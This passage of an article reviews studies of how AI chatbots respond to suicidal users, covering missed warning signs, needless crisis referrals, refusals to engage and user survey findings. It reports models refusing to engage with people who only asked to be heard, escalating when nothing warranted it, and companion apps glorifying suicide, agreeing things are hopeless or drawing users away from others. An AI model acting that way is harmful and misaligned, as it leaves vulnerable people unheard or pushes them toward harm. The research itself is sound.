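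When the signs appeared in one message, the support workers found replies good enough in 26% to 59% of conversations with Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. When the same signs were spread across several messages, this fell to between 3% and 6%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did better. Their replies were good enough in 68% to 97% of conversations when the signs were in one message, and in 59% to 87% when they were spread out.

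None of these scenarios involved a plain statement of suicidal intent, so the results don't show how the models would respond to one. But they are relevant to the Sunday when the woman is in real danger. She may mention her therapist's move in one message and the cat in another, perhaps weeks apart, with recipes in between. An assistant that misses a pattern within 21 messages is unlikely to find one spread over a month, even if it has the full conversation history.

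### Alarm in the wrong place

An assistant can also react too strongly. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) gave four models 250 moments from simulated prolonged exposure therapy. In this treatment for post-traumatic stress, patients describe a traumatic memory in detail and stay with the distress until they learn that they can bear it. A therapist who keeps interrupting to reassure them prevents them from learning this.

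The models often interrupted the exercises. The AI judges flagged 274 cases in which a model brought up crisis lines or emergency services when the exercise didn't call for them. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accounted for 139 of these and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for two. In another 49 cases, Gemini treated a patient's memory as if it were happening now. It told a patient who was recalling a hostage-taking to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene.

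Few people do exposure therapy with a general-purpose assistant, but many describe bad things that happened to them years ago. If a company's alarm relied on a model that classified memories as emergencies, the company would send relatives or the police to people who were only talking about the past.

A second experiment in the same paper is less convincing. The researchers took 29 ordinary exercises in challenging unhelpful thoughts and added a line in which the client mentioned, for instance, thoughts of hurting themselves. Judges flagged safety content in 31% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies, up from under 1%. The model typically did the exercise and added a question about safety, which Suhas and colleagues count as interference. But most therapists hearing such a disclosure for the first time would also ask about it, and many would set the exercise aside to do so. The question would be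 unnecessary only if the therapist already knew about the thoughts and had a plan for them.

The researchers blame safety training for these failures, but they didn't compare models with and without it. All the judges were AI models, and their scores differed widely. One gave an average score of 0.52 for therapeutic appropriateness and another gave 0.90. Human experts might also have disagreed. Peart and colleagues describe a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies about mental health and agreed poorly, because some put safety first while others cared more about keeping the person engaged or about cultural context.

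Some models fail in the opposite way, by declining to talk. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models more than 3,000 real social media posts about suicide or self-harm. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, failed to engage with 21% to 28% of them, depending on the collection of posts. Llama-3.1-8B failed to engage with 9% to 19%, while most of the other models almost always engaged. Refusing to give dangerous information is sensible, but these models also refused to engage when people had asked only to be heard.

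Making the models more willing to engage did not make their replies safer. When the researchers labelled the Reddit posts with suicidal themes, the share of posts Llama-3.1-8B failed to engage with fell from 13% to 1%, but the share of its replies with at least one fault rose from 56% to 72%. Across models, the new faults included irrelevant or unreliable sources of support and advice to escalate when nothing in the post warranted it.

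A written protocol worked much better. Clinicians set out how to acknowledge what the person had said, ask about immediate safety and help them find support, with separate instructions for three levels of concern. At the lowest level, the model was to respond with empathy and avoid unnecessary crisis measures. The protocol reduced the share of faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons, and reduced refusals in the models that had refused most. When the models had both the protocol and the labels, at most 3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts were faulty.

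These results are encouraging because a company could adopt such a protocol without building a new model. However, an AI judge scored the replies, and the protocol probably told the models to do many of the things it was scoring. Goel and colleagues also tested only single replies to posts, so we don't know whether the protocol would still work in a long conversation or after ten refusals.

### Why people tell a chatbot

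Audits can't show what suicidal people want from an assistant. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. Just over half had suicidal thoughts during that year.

About 71% of them were already in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both, and only 15% had received no professional care in the past year. The survey probably overstates how many people get care, because being treated for a diagnosed condition was one way to qualify for the survey. Still, it suggests that many people who confide in an assistant are more like the woman with a therapist than someone who has never had any professional help.

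Participants had turned to a chatbot mainly because they saw drawbacks to talking to people. The most common reason, which 62% gave, was not wanting to burden or worry anyone. Just over half feared being judged or misunderstood. About 31% said they couldn't afford professional help, and 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to watch him if the participant went into hospital.

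An automatic alert to a relative would do what the largest group was trying to avoid. People who feel like a burden may be wrong about how others see them, so this objection isn't decisive. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help them. But an unannounced alert gives the user no chance to discover this by asking. A user who has named a friend in advance has at least had one conversation in which the friend agreed to be alerted.

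The person closest to a suicidal user may be part of the crisis. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. In 40% of cases, the trigger was a painful event in a relationship, such as a partner's infidelity, a fight with family or a father's death. One person's only support was the boyfriend they were having trouble with. Another lived in a homophobic area and hadn't come out to family or friends. If a company had alerted the boyfriend in the first case, or family or friends in the second, it might have made the crisis worse.

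### Preferences about crisis help

Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to imagine telling a chatbot, "I'm thinking about killing myself, and part of me wants to do it". That statement is roughly level 4 on the Columbia scale (active ideation with some intent). Participants then ranked six possible responses from best to worst. Three centred on crisis resources or a handover to a human, and three on continuing the conversation and adapting it to the person.

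The researchers turned each ranking into a preference score by taking the average rank of the three conversational responses and subtracting the average rank of the three that offered resources or a handover. First place counts as 1 and last place as 6, so a positive score means the person preferred resources or a handover. Scores range from +3 (5 minus 2), for someone who put those three responses in the top three places, to −3, for someone who put them in the bottom three. Someone with no preference would score about zero.

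Participants without suicidal thoughts in the past year scored +1.30 on average. Those with such thoughts scored +0.54, and those with two or more markers of risk scored +0.07. The people most likely to need crisis help were thus the least keen on it, though on average they still ranked the two kinds of response about equally.

The score is also a poor measure of how people feel about escalation, because it combines giving a crisis line number, which alerts nobody, with a handover to another human. It doesn't measure how people would feel about an alert to a sister or a visit from the police. Across the whole sample, people most preferred the chatbot to acknowledge what the user had said and then show standard crisis resources. They ranked this above showing the resources immediately, so they seem to mind a referral less if the chatbot has first responded to them.

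Participants disagreed sharply about being connected to a human immediately. About 22% ranked it first and 25% ranked it last, when random ranking would put 17% in each place. An assistant that connected everyone automatically would therefore give slightly more people their last choice than their first. Offering the connection as a choice would suit both groups better, at least when the user is in no immediate danger.

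Participants may not benefit from what they said they prefer. They were answering a hypothetical question on an ordinary day, and might want something else in a crisis. People with severe symptoms also tend to be the least willing to seek help, a pattern psychologists call help negation. If the illness lowers the wish for help, then the drop from +1.30 to +0.07 partly reflects the illness, and an assistant that followed the preference would give the least help to the people in most danger.

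But people at higher risk may also know more about crisis services. Some will have spent a night in an emergency department or had police come to their home, and their lukewarm ranking may reflect those experiences. The survey can't separate this explanation from help negation, and both could be true of the same person. Even a mistaken preference matters, because a user who dislikes what happens after a disclosure can close the app or say less the next time.

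Participants rated the importance of crisis detection at an average of 4.16 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly higher than emotional warmth. They rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations highest, at 4.46, followed by openness about the limits of privacy, at 4.34. An assistant that can send alerts could respect all these preferences by telling users beforehand what would trigger an alert and who would read the conversation.

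### Whether a suggestion leads to contact

Suggesting professional or crisis support was among the most common responses participants had seen from a chatbot, and most approved of it. But Varadarajan and colleagues found no association between receiving these suggestions and later contacting a professional. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. They were also more closely associated with contacting a professional than suggestions of professional help were.

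This evidence is limited. People with close friends may mention them to a chatbot, which then suggests calling them, but these people would be more likely to call a friend anyway. About 89% of participants had received a suggestion of professional or crisis support, which left few people to compare them with. The margin of error ranges from a decrease of about a third in the odds of contacting a professional to an increase of 86%. Still, a friend may be easier to contact than a clinic late at night, and an assistant can easily suggest texting one.

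Most of the people who wrote to Ajmani and colleagues did something constructive after talking to the chatbot. About 22% used a coping skill it suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. Another 16% went to sleep, which may be a good outcome for someone in distress. One person calmed down enough to wait until morning and call their regular therapist.

No participant reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One was frustrated that it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and eventually went to bed. More than half had never tried a helpline in any crisis.

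This doesn't show that referrals are useless. Only four of the 53 had turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal, and the rest may have had less reason to call. The sample is also too small to detect an uncommon but valuable response. If one user in 100 called a crisis line after a referral, a survey of 53 people would, more often than not, find no callers. At that rate, the 1.2 million ChatGPT users implied by OpenAI's 2025 estimate would include 12,000 callers a week.

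Ajmani and colleagues also interviewed 16 clinicians and mental health advocates, who wanted chatbots to prepare people to contact someone. A chatbot could ask who in the user's life might be supportive, or let the user practise what to say. One advocate suggested asking whether the user had a person or place to go to for support the next day. Participants had already used chatbots in a similar way. One used a chatbot to draft a message ending a painful friendship.

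For someone who fears being a burden, writing the first text to a friend may be the hardest part of asking for help. If the assistant helps write it, the user chooses the friend, the words and the moment, and the friend hears from the user instead of from a company. Nobody has compared this kind of help with an automatic alert. It would not be enough for someone who won't write to anybody and means to die within the hour.

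### The harms that suicidal users described

About 75% of participants in the November survey found their chatbot conversations helpful or relieving often or very often, and 3% found them harmful that often. People with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit as other participants, but they reported more of nearly every harm, including reliance on the chatbot, shame about using it and conversations that left them feeling worse.

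Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants whether a chatbot had encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced a belief with no basis in fact. Among those with no active suicidal thoughts in the past year, 44% reported at least one of these, compared with 67% of those with active suicidal thoughts and 19 of the 21 people who had been psychiatric inpatients that year. How often people used chatbots for support made no difference.

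The survey can't show whether chatbots treat suicidal people worse. People in a worse state may bring up more dangerous subjects, which gives a chatbot more chances to respond badly, or they may remember bad replies more clearly. Participants also described a year of conversations from memory, and the researchers did not distinguish between chatbot products.

A test with simulated users suggests that some products respond worse when the user is in more danger. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations with public chatbots, using six invented people ranging from teenagers to an older adult. Each had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts and one with a suicide plan. An AI judge marked harmful behaviour, such as agreeing that things were hopeless or drawing the person away from others.

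The companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, averaged 15.1 harmful instances per 20-exchange conversation. Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4. When the user had a plan, the companion apps were much more likely to glorify suicide or encourage the next step. One of the Character.AI characters was designed to be a bully, but even the mildest companion averaged 12 instances. OpenAI makes both GPT-5.5 and the judge that scored the conversations, although the judge gave a competitor's model the best score.

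If a company's assistant behaves like this, fixing that behavior is more urgent than fixing its alerts. An alarm might bring a relative to the door while the chatbot was still encouraging the user to attempt suicide. Nearly half of the conversations with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which are among the safer assistants, also contained at least one harmful instance.

Generic or repetitive replies were also among the behaviours most strongly associated with feeling worse afterwards, and 81% of participants in the survey had received them. One participant complained that the chatbot didn't pick up where they had left off and gave the same answers as before. Another felt worse when ChatGPT forgot what they had told it.

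About one participant in six said that AI was the only support they used, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. An alert to a chosen contact is hardest to arrange for people like them. Of all participants, 40% said they had turned to a chatbot partly because they had nobody they trusted to talk to.
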